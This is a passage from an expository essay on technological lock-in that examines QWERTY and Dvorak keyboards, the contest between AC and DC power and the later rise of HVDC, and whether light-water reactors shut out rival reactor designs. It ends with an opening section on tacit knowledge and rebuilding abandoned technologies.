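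The lock-in that David describes could have protected QWERTY against a layout a few per cent better, but probably not against one that was 75% better. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that if retraining really repaid its cost in ten days, it would do so at least 23 times over in a year. An employer would profit even if most of the typists left within months, so the fear of losing trained staff could hardly explain why large offices didn't retrain their typists. With a gain of 2.6%, however, many typists would leave before the employer broke even.

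Switching to Dvorak may also relieve pain. Bigler switched in the late 1980s, eventually reached 90 words a minute on Dvorak and 80 on QWERTY, and found that wrist and forearm pain went away. One person's experience is weak evidence, but for someone whose hands hurt, learning Dvorak could be worth a hundred hours even with no gain in speed.

### The dispute over the keyboard

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, concluded that QWERTY is "about as good a design as any alternative". Besides the trials, they relied on early typing contests. In the traditional story, QWERTY's reputation came from a single contest in Cincinnati in July 1888, when Frank McGurrin, supposedly the world's only touch typist, beat a rival on a Caligraph, a machine with a different layout. Liebowitz and Margolis searched the *New York Times* for 1888 and 1889 and found many such contests. In one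 demonstration, Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, and a colleague typed 129 blindfolded. Buyers could see that other layouts worked, and most offices had no typists yet, so a clearly better keyboard had a chance to succeed.

This is good evidence against the idea that one lucky contest made QWERTY the standard. It is weaker evidence that QWERTY won on merit, because Osborne's speeds give little reason to think the Caligraph's layout was worse. Caligraph also joined Remington and other companies in the 1893 trust, so its change to QWERTY doesn't necessarily mean that customers had rejected its keyboard.

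Liebowitz and Margolis add that QWERTY spread with few changes to almost every country with a similar alphabet, where its American lead should have mattered little. The Turkish case suggests that the lead did matter. *Analyzing Turkish F and Turkish E keyboard layouts using learning curves* (2019) reports that Turkey adopted its own standard layout in 1955 and tried to make it compulsory in the public sector, yet a modified QWERTY became dominant. Americans had arranged QWERTY for English, so it is unlikely to be the best layout for Turkish.

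David long declined to debate the details, then replied in a combative draft, *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999). It argues that path dependence does not have to be inefficient, so proving QWERTY adequate would not refute the theory. His *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* (2000) also distinguishes path dependence from market failure.

David also put the burden of proof on those who think the market chose the best design, since economic theory gives no reason to expect that result where network effects or learning are strong. The fact that no firm has replaced QWERTY does not show that it is efficient, because that inference assumes that markets correct such mistakes, which is the point in dispute. A fair comparison would also have to include the old manual machines, since a layout that does little harm on a modern keyboard may have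 done more on those.

David is right that survival does not prove merit. But his 1985 article called QWERTY the wrong system and gave the Navy's figures as a reason, and the draft does not show that those figures are sound. The keyboard remains a plausible example of path dependence, but it is not an established example of the inefficient and avoidable kind, which Liebowitz and Margolis call third-degree.

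### Laboratory markets

Nobody can rerun the history of the typewriter, so Hossain and Morgan (2009), in *The Quest for QWERTY*, set up small laboratory markets in which participants repeatedly chose between two platforms. The experimenters made one platform better and, in some markets, gave the worse one a head start. In an extract on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2009), they report that none of sixty markets got stuck on the inferior platform. Hossain, Minor and Morgan (2011), in *Competing Matchmakers*, found that when one platform was simply more efficient, markets moved to it even where theory allowed both to survive.

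Heggedal and Helland (2012) reproduced the result, even when the worse platform began with a monopoly, but found it was fragile. When they raised what participants earned in some outcomes where the group had not settled on a stable choice, participants no longer reliably moved to the better platform. The change did not affect which platform was best for everyone, which was the less risky choice, or how much a participant could be sure of earning.

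Participants also didn't need a hundred hours of retraining to switch, and outside the laboratory people may prefer what they already have. *The Qwerty Phenomenon* argues that earlier studies rejected lock-in because they left out this status quo bias. The experiments do show that people who can compare the options and switch easily don't necessarily get stuck with one just because it had a head start.

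### A rival that anyone can use

Typists today can switch to Dvorak's layout without buying a special machine, though they still have to retrain. David mentions that the Apple IIc computer of the 1980s had a switch that changed its keyboard to Dvorak, and Windows and Macintosh computers have long included the layout in their settings. Few people have switched, which we would expect if the gain is small, but also if schools teach QWERTY and most people never think about the alternative.

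Whether or not the Dvorak layout is better, QWERTY did not prevent it from being developed. Manufacturers have sold Dvorak keyboards, and anyone can still try one. The case therefore shows low adoption, which the technological completion conjecture allows. But a keyboard layout is unusually easy to preserve, since it is only a list of which key produces which letter. Rival designs that need factories, specialist teams and years of testing may be harder to preserve when few people use them.

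## Why did alternating current displace direct current, and why has direct current returned?

Alternating current (AC) displaced direct current (DC) because electricity has to travel at high voltage to go far without large losses, and in the 1880s only AC's voltage could be changed cheaply. DC survived in uses where it worked better. It returned to long-distance transmission once engineers learned to convert between AC and DC at high voltage.

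### Why distance requires high voltage

Direct current (DC) flows steadily in one direction, while alternating current (AC) reverses many times a second. Either can light a bulb. The power delivered is the voltage (roughly, how hard the supply pushes) multiplied by the current (how much charge flows each second). A power station can therefore send the same power using a large current at low voltage or a small current at high voltage.

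The difference matters because wires resist the current and turn some of the power into heat. If a station sends power $P$ at voltage $V$ through a line with resistance $R$, the current is $I = P/V$ and the loss is

$$I^2R = \left(\frac{P}{V}\right)^2 R.$$

For the same power, doubling the voltage halves the current and cuts the loss in the line to a quarter. If a station sends 10 kilowatts at 100 volts through a line with a resistance of 0.1 ohms, the current is 100 amperes and the line loses 1,000 watts, a tenth of the power. At 1,000 volts, the current is 10 amperes and the line loses 10 watts, a thousandth of the power. If losing a tenth is acceptable, the higher voltage allows a line of the same length with a hundredth of the copper.

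Thomas Edison's DC system ran at 110 volts. At higher voltages, his bulbs flickered and shocks were more dangerous, according to Millard's *Thomas Edison, The Battle of the Systems* (1992). But doubling the length of a low-voltage line without increasing its loss takes four times as much copper, since the wire must be twice as long and have twice the cross-section. Copper was expensive, so customers had to be within about a mile of the station. Edison's first station in New York, which opened on Pearl Street in 1882, lit one square mile. According to ETHW's *AC vs. DC*, Edison estimated that lighting Manhattan below Central Park would take 36 stations. A later three-wire system extended the range to at most about six miles.

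AC avoided this problem with the transformer, which has two coils of wire around an iron core. Alternating current in the first coil creates a changing magnetic field, which produces a voltage in the second. If the second coil has ten times as many turns, its voltage is ten times higher and its current about ten times lower. Power stations could therefore send out AC at high voltage, and transformers near customers could reduce it to a safer level. Transformers could not do this for DC, because a steady current creates a steady field, which produces no voltage in the second coil.

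Engineers could also reach high DC voltages by connecting generators in series. *60 years of HVDC* (Moglestue, 2014), a history of high-voltage direct current, describes a line in Oregon that did this from 1889, transmitting power at 4,000 volts over 22 km. A flood damaged the line in 1890, and Westinghouse, Edison's main competitor, rebuilt it for AC. Connecting rotating machines in series had mechanical limits and cost more than using transformers.

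### Edison against Westinghouse

George Westinghouse had the inventor William Stanley develop a transformer system, and installed the first commercial one in Buffalo in 1886. By the end of 1887, Westinghouse had 68 AC stations to Edison's 121 DC stations. The price of copper doubled between 1886 and 1888, after a French syndicate cornered the market, which helped AC because low-voltage DC lines needed more copper.

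Edison argued that AC would kill people. His engineers electrocuted dogs, calves and horses to prove it, and the experiments influenced a commission that was looking for a new method of execution. He also doubted that AC would be profitable, partly because it could not yet provide cheap and flexible power for machinery, and told the financier Henry Villard that it was "not worth the attention of practical men".

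*The Old GE, 1886-1986* (Wise, 2024) describes the 1880s as a stalemate, with DC cheaper in dense cities and AC better where customers were spread out. Nikola Tesla and Galileo Ferraris had independently invented an AC motor, but the first really useful ones came from the German company AEG and the Swiss company Oerlikon in about 1890. In 1891 the two companies sent AC power 111 miles to an exhibition in Frankfurt, when most lines were shorter than five miles.

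The company developing Niagara Falls chose AC in 1893, and Westinghouse's generators began supplying power there in 1895. By then Edison had left the industry. Wise recounts that Edison's company merged with Thomson-Houston, which already sold both AC and DC systems, in 1892. The merged company, General Electric (GE), soon competed with Westinghouse in AC.

### A gateway between the networks

DC still had valuable customers, although many engineers now expected it to disappear quickly. Trams and lifts used DC motors because these motors started heavy loads well and gave good control over speed. Aluminium smelters needed DC for electrolysis. The DC networks Edison had designed for city centres served the densest and most profitable markets, and replacing them would have meant replacing customers' motors too.

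The rotary converter made this unnecessary. An AC motor can drive a DC generator, and in 1887 the inventor Charles Bradley combined the two in a single machine. His attorney thought the idea too obvious to patent, but the attorney's law partner obtained a patent.

In 1988, Paul David and Julie Bunn described the converter as a gateway technology, one that lets otherwise incompatible systems work together. In a French version of their account, *L'économie des passerelles technologiques et l'évolution des réseaux* (David and Bunn, 1991), they stress its influence on both the expansion of AC and the "eviction" of DC in the United States between 1890 and 1910.

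Although converters supplied DC, they helped AC displace it. With them, a utility could build one large AC station where land and coal were cheap, and send high-voltage power to its old DC stations. Those stations stopped generating and became substations, where converters fed the existing DC wires. Customers kept their equipment and might not have noticed. Samuel Insull, the president of Chicago Edison, planned to reuse the company's small stations in this way. Once the main supply was AC, a utility could connect new districts to it directly, without extending the DC network.

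In Arthur's model of competing technologies, a lead in adoption matters because users of one technology gain nothing from users of the other. A gateway between the two weakens that effect. Owners of DC motors could benefit from cheap AC generation without giving up their motors, which made Edison's early lead less of an obstacle to AC but also gave the owners less reason to replace the motors.

*Report of a Workshop on "History & Theory of Infrastructure"*, by Edwards, Jackson and colleagues (2007), concludes that such mergers are the usual outcome when incompatible systems compete, and that one system rarely wins outright. It adds that a gateway needs both hardware and agreement between people. Patents were the obstacle here. GE owned Bradley's patent on the converter and Westinghouse owned Tesla's on AC motors, so neither could freely sell a complete system. They settled in 1896 by sharing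 about 300 patents, which they then used to sue smaller competitors.

AC displaced DC slowly. Mixed AC and DC systems were the main form of supply in the early twentieth century. Even at Niagara, the largest customer converted its power to 600-volt DC for trams. In 1900 electricity drove only 5% of the machinery in American industry, and most of that electricity was DC. Electricity did not drive more than half until the 1920s, by which time it was mainly AC. The New York utility Consolidated Edison supplied DC to a few customers until 2007, partly to run what American Scientist's *Edison's Final Revenge* calls "ancient DC motors" in lift machinery.

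### Merit or chance?

The historian Thomas Hughes rejected the idea that electric power developed by an inevitable logic. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) says that engineers often faced choices with no unique technical solution. This is true of many details, but AC's victory in long-distance transmission was probably not accidental. With the equipment of the 1890s, no other system could change voltage as cheaply, and companies in several countries made the same choice.

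The history of the Niagara project supports this. In 1890 its managers were still considering compressed air, water pipes and moving cables as ways to transmit power, and Westinghouse personally recommended compressed air. The managers chose AC only after the Frankfurt demonstration. The first version of AC to win a large contract was the two-phase system Westinghouse favoured, which used two alternating currents that peak at different times. The three-phase system shown at Frankfurt later proved better and became the standard.

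AC also won some customers for reasons unrelated to distance. In 1892 the owner of a new cotton mill in South Carolina had two offers of DC equipment at half the price of GE's AC system. He chose AC after the GE salesman pointed out that cotton spindles have to turn at a constant speed, which AC motors did naturally and DC motors had failed to do at a mill in Connecticut.

Local politics delayed AC in Britain but did not prevent it from becoming the standard. In 1888 Sebastian Ferranti designed a station at Deptford, outside London, to send out AC at 10,000 volts and light a million bulbs. But London's municipalities were allowed to keep their own small and expensive supplies, so the station never got the market it needed. Strict safety rules also stopped AC from spreading in Britain for a time.

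### The return of high-voltage direct current

AC works less well over long distances because a line stores energy in the electric and magnetic fields around it, and those fields must discharge and build up again each time the current reverses. The current needed to do this uses some of the line's capacity. Longer lines need more of this current, until they can no longer carry enough useful power to be worth building. With DC, the fields build up only once, when the line is switched on. Undersea cables store much more energy per kilometre than overhead lines, so DC can be the better choice for sea crossings of only tens of kilometres.

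To use this advantage, engineers needed a way to convert AC to DC after a transformer had raised its voltage, and then back to AC at the far end. The first device that could do so was the mercury-arc valve, a sealed bulb of mercury vapour that lets current through in only one direction. Peter Cooper Hewitt demonstrated it in 1902 and the Swiss company Brown Boveri began selling it in 1913, but only for factories and railways, at up to about 2,500 volts. At higher voltages, current tended to jump backwards through the valve and could destroy it.

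In 1929 Uno Lamm, an engineer at the Swedish company ASEA, patented a way to control this fault by placing extra electrodes along the current's path. Making the design reliable took another two decades of trial and error. ASEA sometimes ran its high-power tests at night to avoid disrupting the local grid. In 1954 it opened the first commercial HVDC link, a cable between the Swedish mainland and the island of Gotland.

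From the late 1960s, engineers replaced mercury valves with thyristors, silicon switches that are smaller and waste less power. The links then grew much larger:

| Year | Link | Converter | Distance | Power | Voltage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Gotland, Sweden | Mercury-arc | 98 km | 20 MW | 100 kV |
| 1970 | Pacific Intertie, United States | Mercury-arc | 1,300 km | 1,440 MW | 500 kV |
| 1987 | Itaipu, Brazil | Silicon | 780 km | 6,300 MW | 600 kV |
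| 2010 | Xiangjiaba–Shanghai, China | Silicon | 1,980 km | 6,400 MW | 800 kV |
| 2013 | Rio Madeira, Brazil | Silicon | 2,375 km | 7,100 MW | 600 kV |

These figures come from Moglestue, who writes for the magazine of ABB, the company formed by the merger of ASEA and Brown Boveri. ABB sells this equipment and had supplied more than half of the world's 170 HVDC projects by 2014. Even so, Moglestue thinks DC can never fully replace AC.

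One difficulty with DC was cutting off a faulty line. When a switch opens, current keeps flowing through the air between its contacts. AC falls to zero twice in each cycle, when the switch can interrupt it, but DC has no such zero points. This long restricted high-voltage DC to simple layouts, until ABB developed a suitable breaker in 2012.

Transistor-based converters, which ABB introduced in the 1990s, can feed an island or an oil platform that has no generators of its own, and can connect offshore wind farms. Links between countries also let each country keep fewer power plants on standby, according to an interview published by GE, because neighbouring grids are unlikely to fail at the same time.

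The transistor converters partly fit Bostrom's idea that general progress can make a neglected technology easy to develop, because ABB adapted them from industrial motor drives. The mercury valves don't fit it, because ASEA worked on them for decades, with a state-owned utility following its progress and a parliament willing to approve the first link. DC's continued use also mattered, because railways and factories were paying for low-voltage valves forty years before anyone could sell a high-voltage link. For a rival design without such customers, the necessary component might have taken much longer to develop.

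### What reaches the wall socket

DC has also become more common at the consumer end of the grid. Solar panels produce it, batteries store and release it, and computer chips run on it. Andy Boyd of the University of Houston notes that the box on a laptop's power cord almost certainly converts AC to DC, and that the heat it gives off is wasted energy. If a house with AC wiring stores solar power in a battery and later uses it to charge a laptop, the power may go from DC to AC and back twice. If each of the four conversions wastes 5%, about 19% of the energy is lost.

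AI data centres are a better prospect for DC wiring than homes are. A cabinet of AI chips that uses 100 kilowatts would need 2,000 amperes at 50 volts but only 125 at 800 volts. Because the power lost in a conductor rises with the square of the current, the same conductor would waste 1/256 as much power at the higher voltage. One company can also choose both the wiring and the computers, so it doesn't have to wait for anyone else to change.

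In homes, however, sockets and appliances would have to change together, as with a new plug standard. The converter on the cord is a small gateway, like Bradley's machine. It lets people use DC devices without rewiring their homes and wastes only a little energy, so few of them have reason to want a different socket.

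## Did light-water reactors shut out better ones?

Light-water reactors owe much of their dominance to a head start from the US Navy, but there is only weak evidence that another design would have served people better. They also have not completely shut out other designs. Canada built its nuclear industry on a different one, and China and Russia generate power with reactor types that Western countries abandoned.

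### How reactor designs differ

In a reactor, neutrons split heavy atoms, usually uranium-235. Each split, or fission, releases heat and more neutrons, which can split other atoms. A coolant carries the heat away, usually to make steam for a turbine. Most designs also need a moderator, a material that slows the neutrons, because slow neutrons are much more likely to split uranium-235.

A light-water reactor uses ordinary water as both coolant and moderator. In a boiling-water reactor, the water turns to steam in the core. In a pressurized-water reactor, high pressure keeps the water liquid, and it heats a second circuit that makes the steam. Ordinary water is cheap, but it absorbs some of the neutrons. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, which is too little to sustain a chain reaction in ordinary water, so these reactors need uranium enriched to contain up to about 5% uranium-235.

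Heavy water contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, and absorbs far fewer neutrons than ordinary water, so heavy-water reactors can run on natural uranium. However, heavy water is expensive to produce. Gas-cooled reactors use carbon dioxide or helium as the coolant and graphite as the moderator, and can run much hotter than water-cooled ones.

Fast reactors have no moderator, and most use liquid sodium as the coolant. Fission by fast neutrons releases enough spare neutrons to turn uranium-238, which makes up 99.3% of natural uranium, into plutonium, so a fast reactor can breed more fuel than it uses. In most molten-salt reactors, the fuel is dissolved in a hot liquid salt that also carries away the heat, at close to atmospheric pressure.

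The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts operating power reactors by type in *In Operation & Suspended Operation Reactors*. Its figures for July 2026 were:

| Design | Coolant | Moderator | Reactors | Capacity (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-water | Ordinary water | Ordinary water | 353 | 342,710 |
| Heavy-water | Heavy water | Heavy water | 46 | 24,300 |
| Water-cooled graphite (the Chernobyl type) | Ordinary water | Graphite | 7 | 6,475 |
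| Gas-cooled | Carbon dioxide | Graphite | 8 | 4,685 |
| Fast | Liquid sodium | None | 2 | 1,380 |
| High-temperature gas-cooled | Helium | Graphite | 1 | 150 |

Light-water reactors make up 90% of the world's nuclear capacity. Their share has grown slightly since July 2015, when it was about 88.5% according to the European Nuclear Society's *Reactor types, world-wide*.

### Cowan's argument

Robin Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) explains this dominance with Arthur's model of competing technologies. It argues that light water won because the US Navy developed it early and heavily, and that it was already entrenched when other designs were ready for the market.

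In the early 1950s nobody knew which design was best. Studies that Theodore Stern summarized in 1954 put the cost of a kilowatt-hour at 6.4 mills (tenths of a cent) from a boiling-water reactor, 6.5 from a fast breeder, 6.8 from a pressurized-water reactor and 10.3 from a sodium-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor. Stern warned that even the gap between 6.4 and 10.3 might be within the margin of uncertainty.

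The Navy couldn't wait for better estimates. It wanted submarines that could stay underwater without needing air for a diesel engine, and Hyman Rickover, the officer in charge, chose water as the coolant while some comparative studies were still unfinished. The Navy also tried one alternative. According to *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development* (Vine, 2011), Westinghouse developed a pressurized-water reactor for the first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, and GE developed a sodium-cooled one for the second, the *Seawolf*. The *Nautilus* first sailed on nuclear power in January 1955. The sodium reactor proved unsuitable for use at sea, and the Navy replaced it with a pressurized-water one. By the end of 1960 the United States had launched 13 nuclear ships and was building 33 more.

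Civilian nuclear power inherited the Navy's design through Rickover's cancelled project to build a reactor for an aircraft carrier. When the project was in danger, he proposed a power station on land as a fallback, since his engineers could apply what they learned to a later carrier. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for reactors, wanted to do more research first but lost the argument. The station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957, with a capacity of 60 MW. Westinghouse designed it and Rickover's staff controlled it.

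GE and Westinghouse then sold reactors under fixed-price contracts, which the industry called "turnkey", and bore any unforeseen costs themselves. In 1963 GE promised electricity from a plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for 4 mills per kilowatt-hour, 60% less than the Atomic Energy Commission had quoted the year before. Within four years utilities had ordered 75 nuclear plants, all of them light-water.

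Liebowitz and Margolis expect the owner of a better technology to subsidize its early users. The owners of the leading technology, the light-water reactor, did this before most rival reactors were ready for sale.

Exports extended the lead of light-water reactors. For more than a decade after the Second World War, the United States had a monopoly on enriched uranium, so other countries started with designs that could use natural uranium. Canada chose heavy water, while Britain and France chose gas and graphite. The United States later shared its enrichment technology and subsidized reactors in Europe, but only of types that Americans had tested. In 1970 France decided to build a series of pressurized-water reactors under a Westinghouse licence. Cowan describes a loop in which Europe's willingness to drop its own designs reassured American utilities, and the rush of American orders reassured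 the Europeans.

Finally, builders learned from each plant how to make the next one more cheaply. Cowan cites an estimate by Martin Zimmerman that completing the first plant reduced the cost of later ones by 12%, and completing the second reduced it by another 4%.

Those savings seem too small, and fade too quickly, to protect a much worse design. A rival could have caught up after a few plants if someone had paid for them. Buyers also ordered large reactors before anyone could learn much from running similar ones. Irwin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian, whose history Cowan used, point out that in 1968 the largest light-water reactor with at least a year of operation produced 200 MW, while the average reactor ordered that year was to produce 926 MW. Buyers were relying on the makers' forecasts of falling costs, which proved far too optimistic, so light water's early lead may have owed more to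 confidence in those forecasts than to operating experience.

### Was light water worse?

Cowan calls a technology superior if people would have benefited most from it had it been the one to survive. To apply that standard to gas-cooled reactors, we would need to know how good they would have become after hundreds had been built. Showing that they were more reliable or less reliable than light-water reactors in 1987 is not enough.

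Cowan's evidence was more limited. It included operating records up to 1987, in which heavy-water reactors did better than light-water ones, but these records were not adjusted for differences in regulation between countries. Light water did much better when national averages were compared, largely because of very good results in Belgium and Sweden, but heavy water was still ahead. Cowan also noted that Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors had been more reliable than other types since the mid-1980s.

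Light water's record has improved a lot since then. Every operating American power reactor uses light water, and according to IAEA figures, over three recent years these reactors were available to produce 93% of their maximum output, against 82% for all the world's reactors. The figures undermine the claim that light water is unreliable, but they don't show that it was the best choice in 1960, because a design with hundreds of working examples should improve in this way.

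Another complaint is that light-water reactors waste fuel. John Lindberg, in Nuclear Engineering International, says the industry classes 96% of the contents of spent fuel as waste although other designs could use it. How much this disadvantage matters depends on the price of uranium. Planners in the 1950s expected uranium to run short, so breeder reactors seemed essential, but prospectors then found much more of it. A reactor that saves cheap fuel but costs more to build would struggle to compete even if light water had had no early advantage.

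Safety is harder to compare because light-water designs have changed. American utility executives surveyed in the early 1980s wanted safer and simpler reactors but rejected any radical departure from proven technology. The industry responded by developing light-water reactors that rely more on natural forces, such as gravity, to cool the core in an emergency. This is evidence against the property objection, since revising the dominant design provided more of the safety people wanted. But we would also expect buyers who were locked in to reject a radical departure.

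### Two countries that chose differently

Britain gave gas-cooled reactors decades of government support. It opened its first at Calder Hall in 1956, and by the late 1950s it produced more nuclear electricity than any other country. It then built nine more stations of this type, called Magnox, but kept increasing their size and so never got the savings of repeating a standard design. The advanced gas-cooled reactors that followed still make up eight of the country's nine operating reactors, according to the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Performance Report 2025*.

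Yet Britain chose a pressurized-water reactor for its next station, Sizewell B, which opened in 1995. Vine attributes the choice to the vast experience other countries had by then gained with the type. This supports Cowan, since Britain gave up its own working design partly because other countries were using another. But the British programme had also been expensive and slow, so it was not obvious that Britain should build more gas-cooled reactors.

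Canada stayed with heavy-water reactors. Its first demonstration plant started up in 1962, and by 2011 it had 22 operating CANDU reactors and had sold others to Argentina, China, Romania and South Korea. India built its own version. A rival design could evidently support a national industry for sixty years without overtaking light-water reactors.

Governments might hesitate to buy a CANDU partly because operators can refuel it while it runs, which makes it easier to produce plutonium for weapons. Canada never used it for that purpose, but Vine writes that India did. Canada ended nuclear cooperation with India after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Whether heavy water was the better design therefore depends partly on how much weight one gives to the spread of nuclear weapons.

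### Failed designs or too little practice?

The other rivals had much less experience, and many of their large plants did badly.

The United States built two high-temperature gas-cooled power reactors. The first, a 40 MW plant at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, ran from 1967 to 1974. It worked well after engineers fixed a problem with cracking graphite. The second, at Fort St. Vrain in Colorado, was eight times as powerful and had many untried parts. Its helium circulators had water-lubricated bearings, and more than 1,000 gallons of water leaked into the reactor system over the plant's life. The plant closed in 1989, having produced only 15% of the electricity it could have at constant full power.

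The leaks are poor evidence against helium cooling, because the fault was in the bearings and a later plant could have used different ones. But no later plant followed. Utilities had ordered ten larger reactors from the maker, General Atomics, but cancelled them all. Vine attributes the cancellations partly to weak demand for electricity. However, Cowan notes that three of the six utilities were planning light-water plants at the same time and did not cancel any of those. Utilities that had to cut back seem to have cut the unfamiliar design first.

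The failures of sodium-cooled reactors are harder to excuse, because sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water, however well engineers design the plant. Japan's Monju reactor had a sodium leak and fire in 1995, months after it joined the grid. It hardly ran again, and the government decided in 2016 to dismantle it. France's 1,200 MW Superphénix joined the grid in 1986 and closed in 1997 after repeated technical trouble, although its smaller predecessor, Phénix, had started up successfully. Part of the fuel in Fermi 1, near Detroit, melted in 1966. Vine thinks Fermi 1 was premature, because its builders hadn't waited for the lessons of EBR-II, a smaller experimental reactor in Idaho that ran successfully for three decades.

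Russia's experience suggests that persistence helps. Its BN-600 reactor started up in 1980 and had a series of sodium leaks in the early 1990s, some of which caused fires. The operators kept it running, and Vine describes its later performance as very good. A similar accident effectively ended Monju's operation. If Russia had given up on BN-600 in 1995, people might now cite it as more proof that sodium cooling doesn't work.

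But Russia builds many more pressurized-water reactors than fast ones, even though it has more experience with sodium coolant than any other country and the Soviet Union was largely cut off from American salesmen and subsidies. This preference is some evidence that water is cheaper or easier to manage. It isn't decisive, because the Soviet navy had put pressurized-water reactors in its submarines too, and may have given the design the same kind of head start.

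Molten-salt reactors have the least operating experience. The Molten-Salt Reactor Experiment at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran from 1965 to 1969 and produced up to about 8 MW of heat but no electricity. It showed that a reactor could run on circulating liquid fuel. The United States never built the larger plant that should have come next, and spent most of its breeder money on sodium-cooled designs instead. We can't work out from one small experiment what a commercial molten-salt plant would have cost, or how long its pipes would have lasted.

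These results don't show that every rival was inferior. Early light-water reactors had trouble with fuel and corrosion too, but the Navy and the power companies had enough money and plants to correct the faults. But if the rivals' defenders blame every failure on a lack of practice, no result could ever count against a design. BN-600 shows that sodium-cooled plants can work, but not that they can produce electricity as cheaply as the water-cooled plants Russia builds alongside them.

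### Rules written for water

Regulation can keep out even a rival reactor that would cost no more to build. Lindberg argues that nuclear rules developed alongside light-water reactors, and that this makes things particularly difficult for other designs in countries that follow the detailed, legalistic approach of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

The NRC's general design criteria set minimum requirements for water-cooled plants. Its emergency cooling rules are written for solid fuel in metal tubes that water must keep from overheating. The designer of a molten-salt reactor, which uses liquid fuel, must work out which rules apply, ask for exemptions from others and persuade the regulator that the substitutes are safe. The first applicant does most of this work and later ones can copy the answers, so licensing is another source of increasing returns to adoption.

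Many of the rules record what engineers learned from faults and accidents in water-cooled plants. A molten-salt reactor avoids some of those dangers but has others that regulators know less about. Some of the extra scrutiny would therefore be sensible even if regulators had no bias towards water-cooled designs.

Unlike the cost of building the first few plants, a government can lower this barrier by changing its own rules. In 2018 the NRC published guidance that adapts its criteria to other designs, including sodium-cooled and high-temperature gas-cooled reactors. A 2019 law required it to produce a licensing framework for any reactor technology by the end of 2027.

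The NRC has also begun to approve such plants. On 9 November 2026 it issued a construction permit for four Xe-100 reactors, which use helium and graphite, at a Dow chemical site in Seadrift, Texas. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) calls it the first American construction permit for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly 60 years. The previous one was for Fort St. Vrain in 1968. The review took 18 months, according to Joule Post's *NRC Grants Xe-100 Construction Permit for 320 MW Dow Plant* (2026), and the plant will need a separate operating licence before loading fuel. The permit was the NRC's third construction permit of the year for an advanced reactor, according to gHale's *Construction Permit Approved for TX Nuclear Facility* (2026).

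### The rivals in 2026

The main non-light-water projects had reached these stages by December 2026:

| Project | Design | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| BN-600 and BN-800, Russia | Sodium-cooled fast | 1,380 MW together | Operating since 1980 and the mid-2010s |
| HTR-PM, China | High-temperature gas-cooled | 150 MW | In commercial operation since December 2023 |
| TMSR-LF1, China | Thorium molten-salt | 2 MW, experimental | At full power in June 2024 |
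| BREST-OD-300, Russia | Lead-cooled fast | 300 MW | Construction began in 2021 |
| PFBR, India | Sodium-cooled fast | 500 MW | Construction began in 2004; not operating in July 2026 |
| Natrium, Wyoming | Sodium-cooled fast | 345 MW | Under construction, due in 2031 |
| Long Mott, Texas | High-temperature gas-cooled | 320 MW | Construction permit in November 2026 |

In 2023, the operators of China's commercial-scale gas-cooled plant cut off the active cooling to each of its two reactors in turn, and both cooled down without emergency systems or human intervention. Engineers had previously demonstrated this only in experimental reactors in Germany and China. The tests are good evidence about the safety of these small reactors, but not about their cost.

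The Chinese molten-salt reactor, in the Gansu desert, is much further from commercial use. Yam News's *Mainland China Develops Next-Generation Nuclear Power* (2026) traces the project to 2011. The reactor first sustained a chain reaction in October 2023, and a year later researchers added thorium, a metal that becomes a usable fuel, uranium-233, when it absorbs neutrons. In November 2025 they reported that this conversion had taken place. If the reactor overheats or loses power, a plug of frozen salt melts and the fuel drains into a tank below, where the reaction stops. The main obstacle is corrosion, since the salt is at 600 to 700°C and the pipes would have to last for decades. The researchers have developed a nickel alloy that corrodes more slowly. They plan a 10 MW reactor next and a demonstration plant of about 100 MW around 2035.

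The Texas project is entering the market as Lindberg recommends, by starting with a use that light water serves badly. It will mainly supply high-temperature steam to the chemical works, and it will sell spare electricity to the grid. Water in a light-water reactor reaches only a little over 300°C, so the chemical works has a reason to choose helium that an ordinary utility lacks. Public money, which helped to put light water ahead, is also supporting this project, as the Department of Energy's *Dow, X-energy Receive Construction Permit for Advanced Nuclear Project in Texas* (2026) confirms.

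Natrium's developer, TerraPower, has to assemble suppliers that a light-water builder could find more easily. World Nuclear News' *TerraPower selects more suppliers for Natrium components* (2026) reports that the company chose twelve in September. Later that month its lead contractor, Bechtel, left the project. TerraPower says that construction will continue while it looks for a replacement and that the plant is still due in 2031, according to Bleizeffer's *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates’ Natrium nuclear power plant project* (2026).

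Even if both American projects succeed, together they will add only 665 MW, about two-thirds of the capacity of one average pressurized-water reactor. The share of light-water reactors will hardly change for many years.

For the technological completion conjecture, however, the number of plants matters less than whether people have obtained the capabilities that light water provides badly or not at all. Light-water reactors cannot supply heat at 700°C, and ordinary ones do not breed more fuel than they use. A special core at Shippingport, which ran on thorium and uranium-233 from 1977 to 1982, did, but ended with only about 1.4% more fissile material than it started with. An experimental fast reactor in Idaho had already demonstrated breeding in 1953, and gas-cooled reactors have supplied very hot gas since the 1960s. People therefore obtained both capabilities early, at least on a small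 scale. They still lack a proven way to provide them at a price that many customers would pay, and sixty years of light-water dominance may have delayed that.

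## Can an abandoned technology be rebuilt once its makers are gone?

People can usually rebuild an abandoned technology, but they may have to relearn much of it by trial and error, even when the plans survive. Bostrom pictures research as sand slowly filling a box, but the box can also lose sand if skills disappear when people stop using them.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Tacit knowledge is skill that people pass on through practice and personal contact and have not fully written down. Most cyclists, for example, can't explain how they stay upright. The sociologist Harry Collins (2001) credits the physical chemist Michael Polanyi with the idea that scientists also depend on such knowledge.

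Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. By the summer of 1971 seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version of the laser could build another in a few days. Yet Collins (1974) reported in *The TEA Set* that nobody he had spoken to had succeeded from written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one with a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff who moved between them.

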